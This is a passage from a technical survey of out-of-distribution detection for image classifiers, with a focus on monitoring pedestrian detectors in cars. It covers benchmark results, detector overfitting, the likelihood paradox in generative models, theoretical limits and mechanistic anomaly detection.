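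The strongest networks do much better on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large network with extensive pre-training. The best AUROC was 99.8% on the iNaturalist plants and 98.8% on OpenImage-O, with miss rates of 1.2% and 5.8%. On the near-OOD sets, the lowest miss rates were 16.9% for NINCO and 33.1% for SSB-hard. ResNet-50, an older and smaller network, missed at least 31% of the plants and 59% of NINCO with every detector.

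These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from the detector that did best on that collection. ViM had the lowest miss rate on the plants and Mahalanobis++ had the lowest on OpenImage-O, but an engineer has to choose a detector before knowing what will appear in front of the camera.

The labels "near" and "far" are also only a rough guide to difficulty. EVA02-L misses a larger share of the textures set (21.2%), which is far, than of NINCO, which is near. In Lee and Kang's tests on CIFAR-100, the maximum softmax probability had a lower average AUROC on the far sets (75.0%) than on the near ones (78.1%).

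### No score is best for every network

Each score's performance varies widely between networks, which the averages don't show. In Lee and Kang's ImageNet tests, the energy score's AUROC ranged from 52.5%, little better than guessing, to 90.4%. Mahalanobis++ ranged from 72.0% on a small network for mobile devices to 94.5% on a recent larger one. A score that works well on a published network may therefore fail on the network used in a particular car.

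Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared detectors across network designs and training methods. On convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels step by step, scores based on how far the top class leads the others did best for near-OOD images, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive for images further from the training data. On vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, the leading scores mostly measured how badly the typical directions of the training features describe a new image. They also cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same design, ResNet-50, but different training recipes. No detector was best for all 56.

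Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest choosing detectors using eight measurements of the trained network, such as how tightly the features of each class cluster. These measurements require no OOD images. A program trained on one network design produced shortlists of detectors for another. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. This comparison favours the shortlists, because each is scored by its best detector, which an engineer would still have to identify.

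### Unknown classes inside ImageNet

In most benchmarks, the OOD images come from a different source than the normal ones, so a detector may score well by detecting differences in style or image quality instead of unfamiliar objects. Rozumnyi and colleagues reduced this problem in Fi-ImageNet-1k, published in September 2026, by taking the OOD images from the ImageNet validation set itself.

Two annotators separately examined 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They had the help of a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples of similar classes, and a third annotator joined them to settle disagreements. They found an ImageNet class in 962 images and could not agree on a label for 980. The remaining 655 show something identifiable that belongs to none of the classes. For example, one image labelled "weasel"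 shows a tayra, a relative of the weasel, and another labelled "electric locomotive" shows a diesel locomotive.

| Network and method | FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, best of 21 detectors | 80.2% |
| EVA02-L, best of 21 detectors | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, best of 21 detectors | 64.4% |
| SigLIP2-g, known class names only | 71.8% |
| SigLIP2-g, NegLabel with dictionary names | 68.9% |
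| SigLIP2-g, NegLabel with names from GPT-5.4 | 51.3% |
| SigLIP2-g, NegLabel with both sets of names | 51.2% |
| SigLIP2-g, NegLabel with the true names of the OOD classes | 6.0% |

The lowest miss rate on the new set among 30 conventional classifiers was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B with the relative version of Mahalanobis++ as the detector. DINOv3-7B is a very large network that learned from unlabelled images before Rozumnyi and colleagues added an ImageNet classifier. EVA02-L had a miss rate of 65.0%, almost four times its rate on NINCO. The new set looks less unusual when measured by AUROC. EVA02-L reaches 84.2% on it and 83.3% on an older set, IN1k-OOD, although its miss rate on the older set is only 48.2%.

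SigLIP2-g, a vision-language model, had the lowest miss rate, 51.2%, using the NegLabel score. GPT-5.4 wrote most of the names that NegLabel added, when asked for 20 categories easily confused with each ImageNet class. The dictionary names contributed almost nothing. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the 522 OOD classes, the miss rate fell to 6.0%. The model's features can therefore separate most of these images, but only if someone has listed the right names in advance.

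Similar names help less with objects that are very unlike the known classes. Across eight vision-language models, NegLabel missed an average of 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants with the dictionary names and 40.4% with GPT-5.4's names. The result on Fi-ImageNet-1k may also slightly overstate how well GPT-5.4's names work, because the annotators used its descriptions when they named the OOD objects.

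The high miss rates on Fi-ImageNet-1k do not apply to unknown objects in general. The set contains only images that the people who built ImageNet mistook for a known class, which selects for difficult cases. The training images probably contain similar mistakes. If they occur at the same rate, 655 in 50,000, there are about 17,000 of them, and a network may have been trained on tayras labeled "weasel". The OOD images would then come from the training distribution, and would be OOD only in the sense that they belong to none of the listed classes.

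Pre-training on more classes helps a little. In seven pairs of otherwise matched networks, pre-training on the much larger ImageNet-21k lowered the miss rate by an average of 4.7 percentage points. One possible reason is that ImageNet-21k includes some of the supposedly unknown classes.

### Detectors that learn to recognise a test collection

Energy and Mahalanobis++ need no OOD examples, but some detectors learn from them. Researchers usually check such a detector by fitting it on half of an OOD collection and testing it on the other half. A good score shows that the detector has not merely memorised individual images, but not that it has learned to detect unfamiliar things in general. A detector fitted on plant photographs, for example, might only respond to leaves, which would not help it detect an unfamiliar vehicle.

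Lee and Kang measured this effect by leaving out whole collections. They fitted each detector twice, first on half of the collection under test and then on halves of all the other collections, and scored the same images with both versions. They call the difference in AUROC "inflation", meaning the part of the result that depends on having learned from the collection under test. They ran the tests on the 11 ImageNet networks and six network designs for CIFAR-100, each trained three times.

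| Detector | ImageNet: same collection | ImageNet: new collection | CIFAR-100: same collection | CIFAR-100: new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, with no fitting | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| Linear fit on 13 summary numbers | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Linear fit on all features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
| Small neural network on all features | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

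On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features beats VarRatio by 9.8 percentage points in the usual test, but by only 2.5 on a new collection. On CIFAR-100, the same fit does 6.1 points worse than VarRatio, so learning from OOD examples harmed detection. The difference between the usual test and a new collection is even larger in FPR@95. On ImageNet, the linear fit misses 5% of OOD images in the usual test and 35% of those from a new collection. On CIFAR-100, the miss rate rises from 26% to 80%.

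The number of parameters in a detector explains little of the overfitting. Lee and Kang fitted detectors with between 13 and about 540,000 parameters to the same 13 inputs on ImageNet. Across that range, AUROC rose from 92.09% to 93.36% on the same collection but stayed close to 90% on a new one.

The inflation depends much more on whether the detector can identify which known classes an image resembles. Lee and Kang tested this by fitting a linear model to the distances to all class means, either in class order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but removes the information about which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points with the distances in class order and 3.1 with them sorted. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8. This is probably because each OOD collection resembles particular classes, as plant photographs might resemble "daisy", and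 the model learns those resemblances.

For a linear fit, the inflation has a simple geometric form. Let d′ be the gap between the average scores of normal and OOD images, in standard deviations. If the features of both groups have the same covariance, the loss of d′ on a new collection is

L(1 − cos θ)

Here L is the distance in feature space from the average normal image to the average image of the new collection, scaled by the covariance, and θ is the angle between the direction of that shift and the direction of the collections used for fitting. If L is 2 and θ is 60 degrees, a fit on the new collection itself would give a d′ of 2, but a fit on the others would give 2 × cos 60° = 1. With normally distributed scores, the AUROC would fall from 92% to 76%. If all the collections lay in the same direction, θ would be zero and both fits would give the same d′. Over 274 combinations of networks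 and inputs on ImageNet, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.975 with the measured inflation.

Fitting on a wider range of OOD examples reduces the inflation but does not remove it. On ImageNet, with the distances in class order, the inflation fell from 13.7 points after fitting on one other collection to 8.3 points after fitting on four.

Choosing a single constant is much safer. Lee and Kang tested a score that subtracts α times the variance of the class distances from the smallest distance. When they chose α on the collection that OpenOOD designates for validation, as researchers commonly do, they found effectively no average inflation (−0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100). Choosing α separately on each collection under test inflated the results by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

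The tuned score reached 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100. Both results are within 0.3 points of VarRatio, which has no constant to choose, so the tuned score gained almost nothing over it. These results support the common practice for this constant, but they do not show that other settings would transfer equally well.

### Errors that make detectors look worse

Other flaws in benchmarks lower the scores. Many OOD collections contain objects from the known classes, and benchmarks count a miss when a detector correctly accepts such an image. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 popular collections with samples that the NINCO team had cleaned of these images. EVA02-L's average miss rate was 22.6% on the full collections and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. For the textures it fell from 21.2% to 9.7%, so contamination explains much of that far set's apparent difficulty. The cleaned samples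 have fewer than 400 images each, which makes the individual figures imprecise.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a more serious error in a test on scanned documents. The test treated memos as OOD, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's record of normal documents included them. The detector, which measures how the network's features change when parts of the network are switched off, had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The score was this low because the detector rated memos as more normal than the other normal documents, which was right given its record.

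Balachandran then removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network five times with different random settings. The detector's average AUROC rose to 0.911. On the same task, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.937, and it beat the more complicated detector both before and after the correction.

A classifier trained on labelled examples can separate memos from other documents almost perfectly, even though the detectors cannot. A similar gap in another benchmark may be a sign of the same mistake. Balachandran's rule flags a benchmark if such a classifier has an AUROC of at least 95% while the better of two standard detectors stays below 65%. In experiments with deliberate leaks, the rule caught 18 of 20 leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases.

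The rule flagged only one of 24 common pairings of image collections, CIFAR-10 as the OOD set for a CIFAR-100 network. That pairing is hard because the broad classes of CIFAR-10 overlap with the narrower ones of CIFAR-100, not because of a leak. The mistake therefore seems uncommon in standard image benchmarks, although the check did not include ImageNet. Balachandran had first reported the low score for memos in an earlier study. The inventors of the underlying detection method had correctly kept their own OOD class out of training.

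### What tests on single photographs leave out

These image benchmarks don't use video, so they don't test whether a monitor that misses an object in one frame would catch it in the next. They also don't account for the consequences of an alarm, because FPR@95 allows a 5% false-alarm rate regardless of what an alarm triggers.

The benchmark results also don't measure harm. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, accepting a diesel locomotive as an electric one counts as one miss, although a car at a level crossing has to stop for both. Accepting an unfamiliar object as an empty plastic bag would also count as one miss, even if the car then hit the object.

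## Why deep networks give weak warning of their own failures

Benchmarks measure how often existing detectors fail, but they do not show whether a better anomaly score would succeed. Some researchers argue that the weakness comes from the way networks learn. They say that a classifier learns what separates its training classes and may discard everything else, and that its confidence reflects doubt between those classes rather than how unfamiliar an input is. In their view, modelling the inputs directly does not fix this, and no detector can work against every possible unknown. A further engineering problem is that nobody has a written specification of "pedestrian" against which a monitor could check an output. If all this is true, a network can fail without any internal sign that a monitor could rely on.

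### Features the network had no reason to learn

A network trained only to tell cars from trucks gains nothing by learning to recognise fur. If a dog shares some of the features the network uses to identify trucks, the network may label it a truck with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from cases like this that classifiers are the wrong tool for finding unfamiliar inputs.

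In their simplest test, they trained a small network on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of new images correctly. They then showed it dogs and tried to detect them as anomalies by Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training task had not required the network to tell dogs from cats and it gave both almost the same features.

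A network trained on only three classes can rely on coarser features than one trained on ImageNet, which has to distinguish more than a hundred breeds of dog. Li and colleagues therefore also tested four ImageNet networks with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both normal and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. No real monitor has the OOD images in advance. Even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a detector with a curved boundary might do better.

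Large networks probably lose less information than this suggests, because Lee and Kang's linear fit reached an average AUROC of 98.9% on ImageNet networks when it had examples from the collection under test. The features usually contain a difference between familiar and unfamiliar objects, but a monitor can't be fitted to that difference without examples of the unfamiliar ones.

Random variation in irrelevant features can hide the one feature that reveals an anomaly. Suppose an image of an unfamiliar object differs from normal images by four standard deviations in one feature and not at all in the others, and that all features are independent and normally distributed. A detector that measures only that feature has an AUROC of over 99%. If it adds up the squared deviations of ten features, including that one, the AUROC falls to about 95%. With 1,000 features, it falls to about 60%.

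Li and colleagues measured this effect in real networks. They computed the main directions of variation in the features of normal and OOD images together, and kept however many gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of OOD images did not suit others. The 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are absent from ImageNet-1k, worsened detection of textures and of the iNaturalist plants.

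Small networks with few classes therefore do discard the information that would reveal an unfamiliar object. Large networks mostly keep it, but it is mixed with hundreds of irrelevant features, and finding it requires examples of the object.

### Confidence as doubt between known labels

A monitor that uses the network's outputs avoids the choice of features, but those outputs measure how uncertain the network is among its known labels, rather than how unfamiliar the input is. A network can be uncertain about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show several things, such as a desk with a laptop and a cup, and have more than one correct label. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less certain about such images than about other ImageNet images. When they used the network's uncertainty to separate these multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

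A network can also assign full confidence to an unfamiliar image. On images of striped textures, all the output scores tested performed about as badly as guessing. A network trained on cars and trucks had the same distribution of confidence on images of dogs as on images of trucks. Across 14 ImageNet networks and three collections of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the usual threshold.

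The problem also occurs in language models. Li and colleagues tested one that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on the kind of text it was trained on. When thresholds on its output scores were set to accept 95% of normal sentence pairs, they also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs drawn from image captions, about the same as a detector that ignored its input. The caption pairs pose the same task, though, so the model may well have answered many of them correctly.

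Deep networks tend to assign lower confidence to unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in their training ensures this. Confidence tends to drop when an object resembles several known classes or none, but not when it happens to have the features of exactly one. Average benchmark performance gives little indication of which kind of object will appear in the road.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

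Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence rises as inputs become more extreme.

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so each unit in a ReLU network is either off or passes its value on. As long as no unit switches, every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. There are only finitely many combinations of on and off units, and Hein and colleagues show that when an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, the combination eventually stops changing. From then on, each logit is a linear function of α. If one logit has a larger slope than all the others, its lead over them grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1.

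Suppose that the logit for "pedestrian" is 0.5α + 1 and the one for "cyclist" is 0.3α + 2. The gap between them is 0.2α − 1, and the probability of "pedestrian" rises as follows:

| α | Gap between the logits | Probability of "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 20 | 3 | 95% |
| 50 | 9 | 99.99% |

The energy score would do no better in this example. At α = 50 the energy is about −26, so the monitor would treat the input as very familiar.

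The theorem holds for almost every direction as long as no two classes have identical weights in the outer regions, and in a trained network they hardly ever do. It does not hold for radial basis function networks, which compute their logits from terms that shrink with the distance to each training example. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the network gives every class nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues considered it an important open problem to guarantee similar behavior in ordinary neural networks.

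As they acknowledge, the theorem does not directly apply to images. A pixel has a maximum brightness, so nobody can multiply a photograph by 50. Experiments show that networks often give high confidence to random noise within the permitted range, but this does not follow from the proof. The theorem is more relevant to inputs without a natural limit. If a clinic enters a creatinine value in micromoles per litre where the model expects milligrams per decilitre, the number is 88 times too large, which could make the model more certain. A simple range check would catch that error.

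Training can also reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to assign every class equal probability on them. Confidence stayed high on images close to the noise, so they searched around each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trained on that instead. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. Extreme inputs are therefore the most treatable part of the problem. The proof does not apply to an electric scooter that looks like a bicycle, because such an image is not far from the training data.

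### Ensembles, outlier exposure and larger networks

Ensembles seem to answer the complaint about confidence, because they separate two kinds of doubt. With entropy H as the measure of doubt, the entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average H of the members + disagreement between the members

In the earlier example of three networks, the disagreement is 0.28 when one of them dissents and 0.0004 when all three are similarly unsure.

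Li and colleagues object that this disagreement is still about labels and shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data the networks would all agree, wrongly implying that no inputs are unfamiliar. They demonstrated the shrinkage with a Bayesian method that keeps a range of plausible settings for a network's last layer. As the number of training images grew, the range narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until it was close to a single network's.

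Their experiment probably makes full ensembles look worse than they are. It varied only a linear layer on top of fixed features, and enough data determine the settings of such a layer. In a deep network, many different settings fit the training data equally well, so networks that agree on all familiar inputs can still differ on unfamiliar ones. But nothing forces them to differ, so they can still agree on a wrong answer.

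Another remedy, outlier exposure, shows the network unfamiliar images during training and penalises it for being confident about them:

loss = usual loss on the training images + α × (loss for departing from equal class probabilities on the outliers)

Li and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network, with α = 0.5 and a separate collection of photographs as the outliers. Detection improved for most collections of new classes but not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on noisy, blurred or otherwise different images of CIFAR-10's own classes. Training a network to be less confident about images that look different also makes it less confident about familiar things when they look different, so a car with such a network would probably recognise fewer pedestrians in fog.

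Adding a class for "anything else" to the network has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The method suits applications with predictable unknowns. These may include a factory camera that records the same few kinds of foreign object, but not a camera on a street.

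Larger networks trained on more data are the most successful remedy so far. The maximum softmax probability missed 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images with ResNet-50 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network with extensive pre-training. On the textures, the miss rate fell from 66.2% to 48.0%. The oracle also improved, but slowly, and even with the largest network its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. The best practical detector did worse than that.

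Some of the improvement may come from turning unknown classes into known ones. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found a sudden rise in AUROC for those pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. This still helps developers, because a network trained on more classes will encounter fewer unfamiliar ones, but it does not mean that the network has become better at detecting the classes it still does not know.

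Higher accuracy on the known classes does not guarantee better detection either. For each of the 56 ResNet-50 networks mentioned in the previous section, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) averaged the results of 21 detectors on eight OOD collections. A network's accuracy did not reliably predict that average. A team that picks the most accurate version of its network may therefore end up with one that is harder to monitor.

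### The likelihood paradox

If classifiers are poorly suited to detecting anomalies, a model of the inputs might work better. A deep generative model learns a probability density over images, and a monitor could reject any image with a low density. The statistical version of this idea dates back to at least 1994, and it seems to measure exactly what defines an OOD input.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with Glow, a generative model that can compute the exact density of any image. The table gives the result in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a higher density.

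| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.39 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.96 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.83 |

In both cases, the model gave the unfamiliar images the higher density. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical house number therefore had a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher density. The model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything that looked like a house number, even though it gave house numbers such high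 density.

In a space with many dimensions, samples can almost never fall near the point of highest density. If 3,072 values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the origin, where every value is zero. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so its distance is about √3,072, or 55.4. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the origin. At 55.4 units, the density is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times lower than at the origin.

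Samples lie far from the origin because there is much more volume there. Suppose two thin shells have the same thickness, one at a distance of 55.4 from the origin and the other at half that distance. The probability density is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher in the inner shell, but its volume is about 10⁹²⁴ times smaller, so it receives practically no samples. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives an illustration in which the origin represents a uniformly grey image. That image has the highest density of all, yet the model will never produce it.

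They concluded that a monitor should check whether an image lies in the typical set, the region where the model's samples fall. Their test computes the negative log density of an image, or the average over a batch, and raises an alarm if it is too far above or below the average for the training data. The test detected the unfamiliar collections in several of the difficult cases. However, its success on the same pair of collections varied drastically between generative models, and it fails when the typical set of the unfamiliar images lies inside the model's typical set.

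The Gaussian example shows why the test can fail. An image in which every value is exactly 1 lies √3,072 units from the origin, so it passes as typical, although a random sample would never be so uniform. A test on the average of the 3,072 values would flag it. Across samples, that average has a standard deviation of only 0.018, so an average of 1 is 55 standard deviations from the expected value of 0. But this second test would accept the origin, which the first rejects. Li and colleagues raise this problem for typicality in general, since someone has to choose which property should be typical.

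### Competing explanations of the paradox

Researchers still disagree about why real models behave like this. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that images of house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The pixel values of these images have nearly the same averages as those in CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is higher. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts the paradox from the variances alone, whatever settings the model learns. In support of this, making images greyer raised their likelihood.

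A second explanation is the design of the models. Kirichenko et al. and Schirrmeister et al. found in 2020 that such models focus on local details and correlations between neighbouring pixels. They therefore assign a high density to any image with the same kind of local structure, whatever it shows.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes critics of the typical-set explanation who attribute the failures to estimation error. If the process that generates the training data never produces house numbers, their true density under that process is practically zero, and a model that assigns them a high density has learned the density badly.

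Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, show how a model can be wrong in this way and still fit its training data well. Simple images vary in fewer independent ways than complex ones. In their three-dimensional example, the normal data lie on a flat sheet with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a tiny thickness ε. A small share δ of the model's probability lies elsewhere, along a thin thread that is long in only one direction. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the centre of the thread is about ten times as dense as the centre of the sheet, yet only one in 1,000 of the model's samples comes from the thread. A model can thus give simple images a very high density while assigning them very little total probability.

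Their detector accepts an image only if the density is high and the data the model generates also vary in many directions around it. They report that this matched or beat the best methods that use the same generative models. They see their account as complementing the one about local pixel structure, which explains why house numbers in particular fall where the density is high but the data vary in few directions.

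Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a density estimated without error would not be enough to detect anomalies, because density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose that a brightness x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no value is more suspicious than another. If the camera stores y = x² instead, the density of y is 1/(2√y), which is 5 for a brightness of 0.1 and 0.56 for a brightness of 0.9. The scene and its probabilities are the same, but a threshold on density would now treat bright pixels as unusual. Anyone who uses densities to find anomalies is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that one way of recording the data is the right one.

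Li and colleagues give evidence that better models of normal data do not make better detectors. They fitted Gaussian distributions to the features of an ImageNet network, and as they deliberately made the fit worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Their one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Normal data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor that uses the correct density for the normal data has an AUROC of about 86%. A monitor that uses a badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, flags the highest values and reaches 92%. But if the unfamiliar data had a mean of −2, the wrong model would score 8% and the correct one still 86%. The best detector therefore depends on where the unfamiliar data lie, which cannot be determined from the density of the normal data.

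The paradox does not affect all models or all kinds of data. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some energy-based models do give lower likelihoods to these outliers, although their densities can be inaccurate there. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why the paradox is rare in tables of measurements. Density estimates should therefore be more useful to a hospital that monitors 20 laboratory values than to a car maker that monitors pixels. For images, developers often model the density of a network's features instead, as the Mahalanobis distance does, but the monitor then depends again on what the classifier happened to learn.

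### No detector covers every unknown

Mathematical results limit how well a cleverer method could handle both means in the example, 2 and −2. Jaziri and colleagues extended a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues by proving that different inputs can produce the same distribution of scores. If inputs with the same score can differ, then any detector that reduces an input to one number will flag some other distribution no more often than it flags normal inputs.

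Suppose a camera delivers four kinds of image equally often, with scores of 1, 1, 2 and 2. A second camera delivers only the first and third kinds. Half of its images score 1 and half score 2, as with the first camera, so no threshold on the score can tell the cameras apart. The first camera could have produced every image from the second, and only the frequencies differ. The example shows a real limitation for someone watching for a changed mix of patients, but it does not prove that a strange object can escape every detector.

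Jaziri and colleagues summarise work by Fang and colleagues (2022) and by Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showing that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if the method has to work for all distributions. A problem is PAC-learnable if some method, given enough training examples, almost always comes as close as one likes to the best achievable error. For OOD detection, this requires some known structure relating normal and unfamiliar inputs, or a restriction on the set of detectors the method can choose from.

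The difficulty is clearest when normal and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose half of all inputs are normal, and half of the normal ones look like a certain image x. The share of unfamiliar inputs that also look like x is 10% in one scenario and 90% in another.

| Decision about x | Errors if 10% of the unknowns look like x | Errors if 90% of the unknowns look like x |
|---|---|---|
| Accept as normal | 5% of all inputs | 45% of all inputs |
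| Raise an alarm | 25% of all inputs | 25% of all inputs |

Accepting x is right in the first world and wrong in the second. The training data contain only normal inputs, so they are the same in both worlds, and any method has to make the same decision in both. Either decision makes the method perform 20 percentage points worse than necessary in one of the worlds, even with a million more training images.

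The problem becomes solvable if every unfamiliar input differs from every normal one by at least 0.1 in some measurement, on a scale from 0 to 1. A monitor can then store the training examples and flag any input that differs from each of them by at least that much. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms disappear as the examples fill the space of normal inputs. But the number of examples needed can be enormous. Putting one in every cell of width 0.1 takes 100 examples for two measurements and ten billion for ten. In practice, normal inputs occupy only a small part of the space, which is why distances between features work at all.

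No learning method works for every distribution, but ordinary classifiers are still useful, and a developer can estimate their error by testing them on held-out examples of the inputs they are meant to handle. The developer of an anomaly detector can't check whether the assumption behind it is true, because nobody can hold out a sample of the unknowns. The theorems are therefore little help in predicting how well a detector will do on a particular street, but they do rule out a guarantee based on normal data alone.

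### No written definition of a pedestrian

Engineers who don't know what faults a system might have usually check its output instead. A sorting program may contain unknown errors, but a second program can confirm that each entry in the sorted list is at least as large as the one before it. This check doesn't require knowing the possible faults, because it relies on a specification of correct output.

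Nobody can write such a specification for "pedestrian". It would need rules for classifying, from the pixels, people in wheelchairs, people behind umbrellas and life-size photographs of people on the side of a bus. A second network could check the first, but it too has learned from examples and may have the same gaps. The definition of an unfamiliar input isn't objective either, because only the user can decide which differences should count. Li and colleagues describe a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If each cat breed is 100 times as common as each dog breed, a model of the breeds will rate any dog as 100 times less normal than any cat, which is useless to someone who wants to find animals that are neither.

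Partial specifications do exist, and they are more useful than this premise implies. People do not vanish between two frames, they are not four metres tall, and a traffic sign does not walk across the road. The last rule would have caught the network's error when it labelled the man with the white board a traffic sign, but not while he was still standing at the kerb. Such rules require no knowledge of the unknown object, but they detect only errors that produce something physically impossible.

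### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A monitor could check whether the network reached its output in an unusual way, rather than whether the input is unusual. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center described this proposal, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022. He was concerned with systems whose results look good for the wrong reason. For example, a camera in a vault may show the same picture whether the diamond is there or someone has put a photograph of it in front of the lens.

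For a pedestrian detector, the method would work roughly as follows. Developers collect inputs on which they trust the network and work out which internal parts produce the label "pedestrian", perhaps those that respond to heads and legs. When a new input gets the same label, the monitor tests whether the same parts produced it, for example by switching off the parts that normally make no difference. If the label changes, something other than the usual process produced the original label, and the monitor raises an alarm. A traffic cone with a reflective band, for instance, might be labeled "pedestrian" because the network has associated such bands with road workers. An output monitor would register only an ordinary confident label, but this one could detect that the parts that respond to heads and legs did not contribute.

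The approach could also avoid some unnecessary alarms. A man on stilts is an anomaly, but if the network recognises him by his head and arms as usual, there is no reason to stop the car. However, the first premise still applies. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, a dog produces nearly the same features as a cat, so the later layers process it as they would a cat, and a monitor of those layers would detect nothing unusual.

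Published results for detectors of this general kind are modest. In Balachandran's corrected document test, the detector that switches off parts of the network did slightly worse than Mahalanobis distance, a much simpler method.

*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) treats the activations in successive layers as a signal and measures how its frequencies change with depth. The change was larger for misclassified inputs, but only by about 0.16 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 55% if the values are normally distributed. A detector that combined many such measurements averaged 79.0%, compared with 50% to 55% for methods based on confidence, but with a spread of 25.3 points. If that spread is a standard deviation over many tests, some must have scored below 50%, since none can exceed 100%. An engineer could not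 rely on such a detector without knowing which tests those were.

### How far the conclusion holds

The premises imply that a developer cannot infer from success on one kind of unknown that the next kind will trigger an alarm, and that normal data alone cannot provide that assurance. They do not imply that networks give no useful warning, as critics sometimes conclude. EVA02-L with a good detector missed only 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants, which is consistent with the theory.

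Deep networks give the weakest warning when an unfamiliar object shares the features of one known class. The network's confidence is then high, the object's distance to the known class is small and the internal process looks normal. The usual detectors therefore fail together, and running several of them on the same network adds little protection. A lidar, a rule about physically possible motion or a network trained on different data may still catch the error, because none of them depends on the features that misled the first network.

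Li and colleagues describe a conflict between making a network robust to changes in appearance, such as fog or a new camera, and detecting those changes. Developers design and train networks to give the same outputs when an object moves, the light changes or the picture becomes noisy. The better they succeed, the less a monitor can learn about such changes from those outputs. This is dangerous only when the network stops labeling objects such as pedestrians correctly.

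## Unfamiliar input and wrong output are different things

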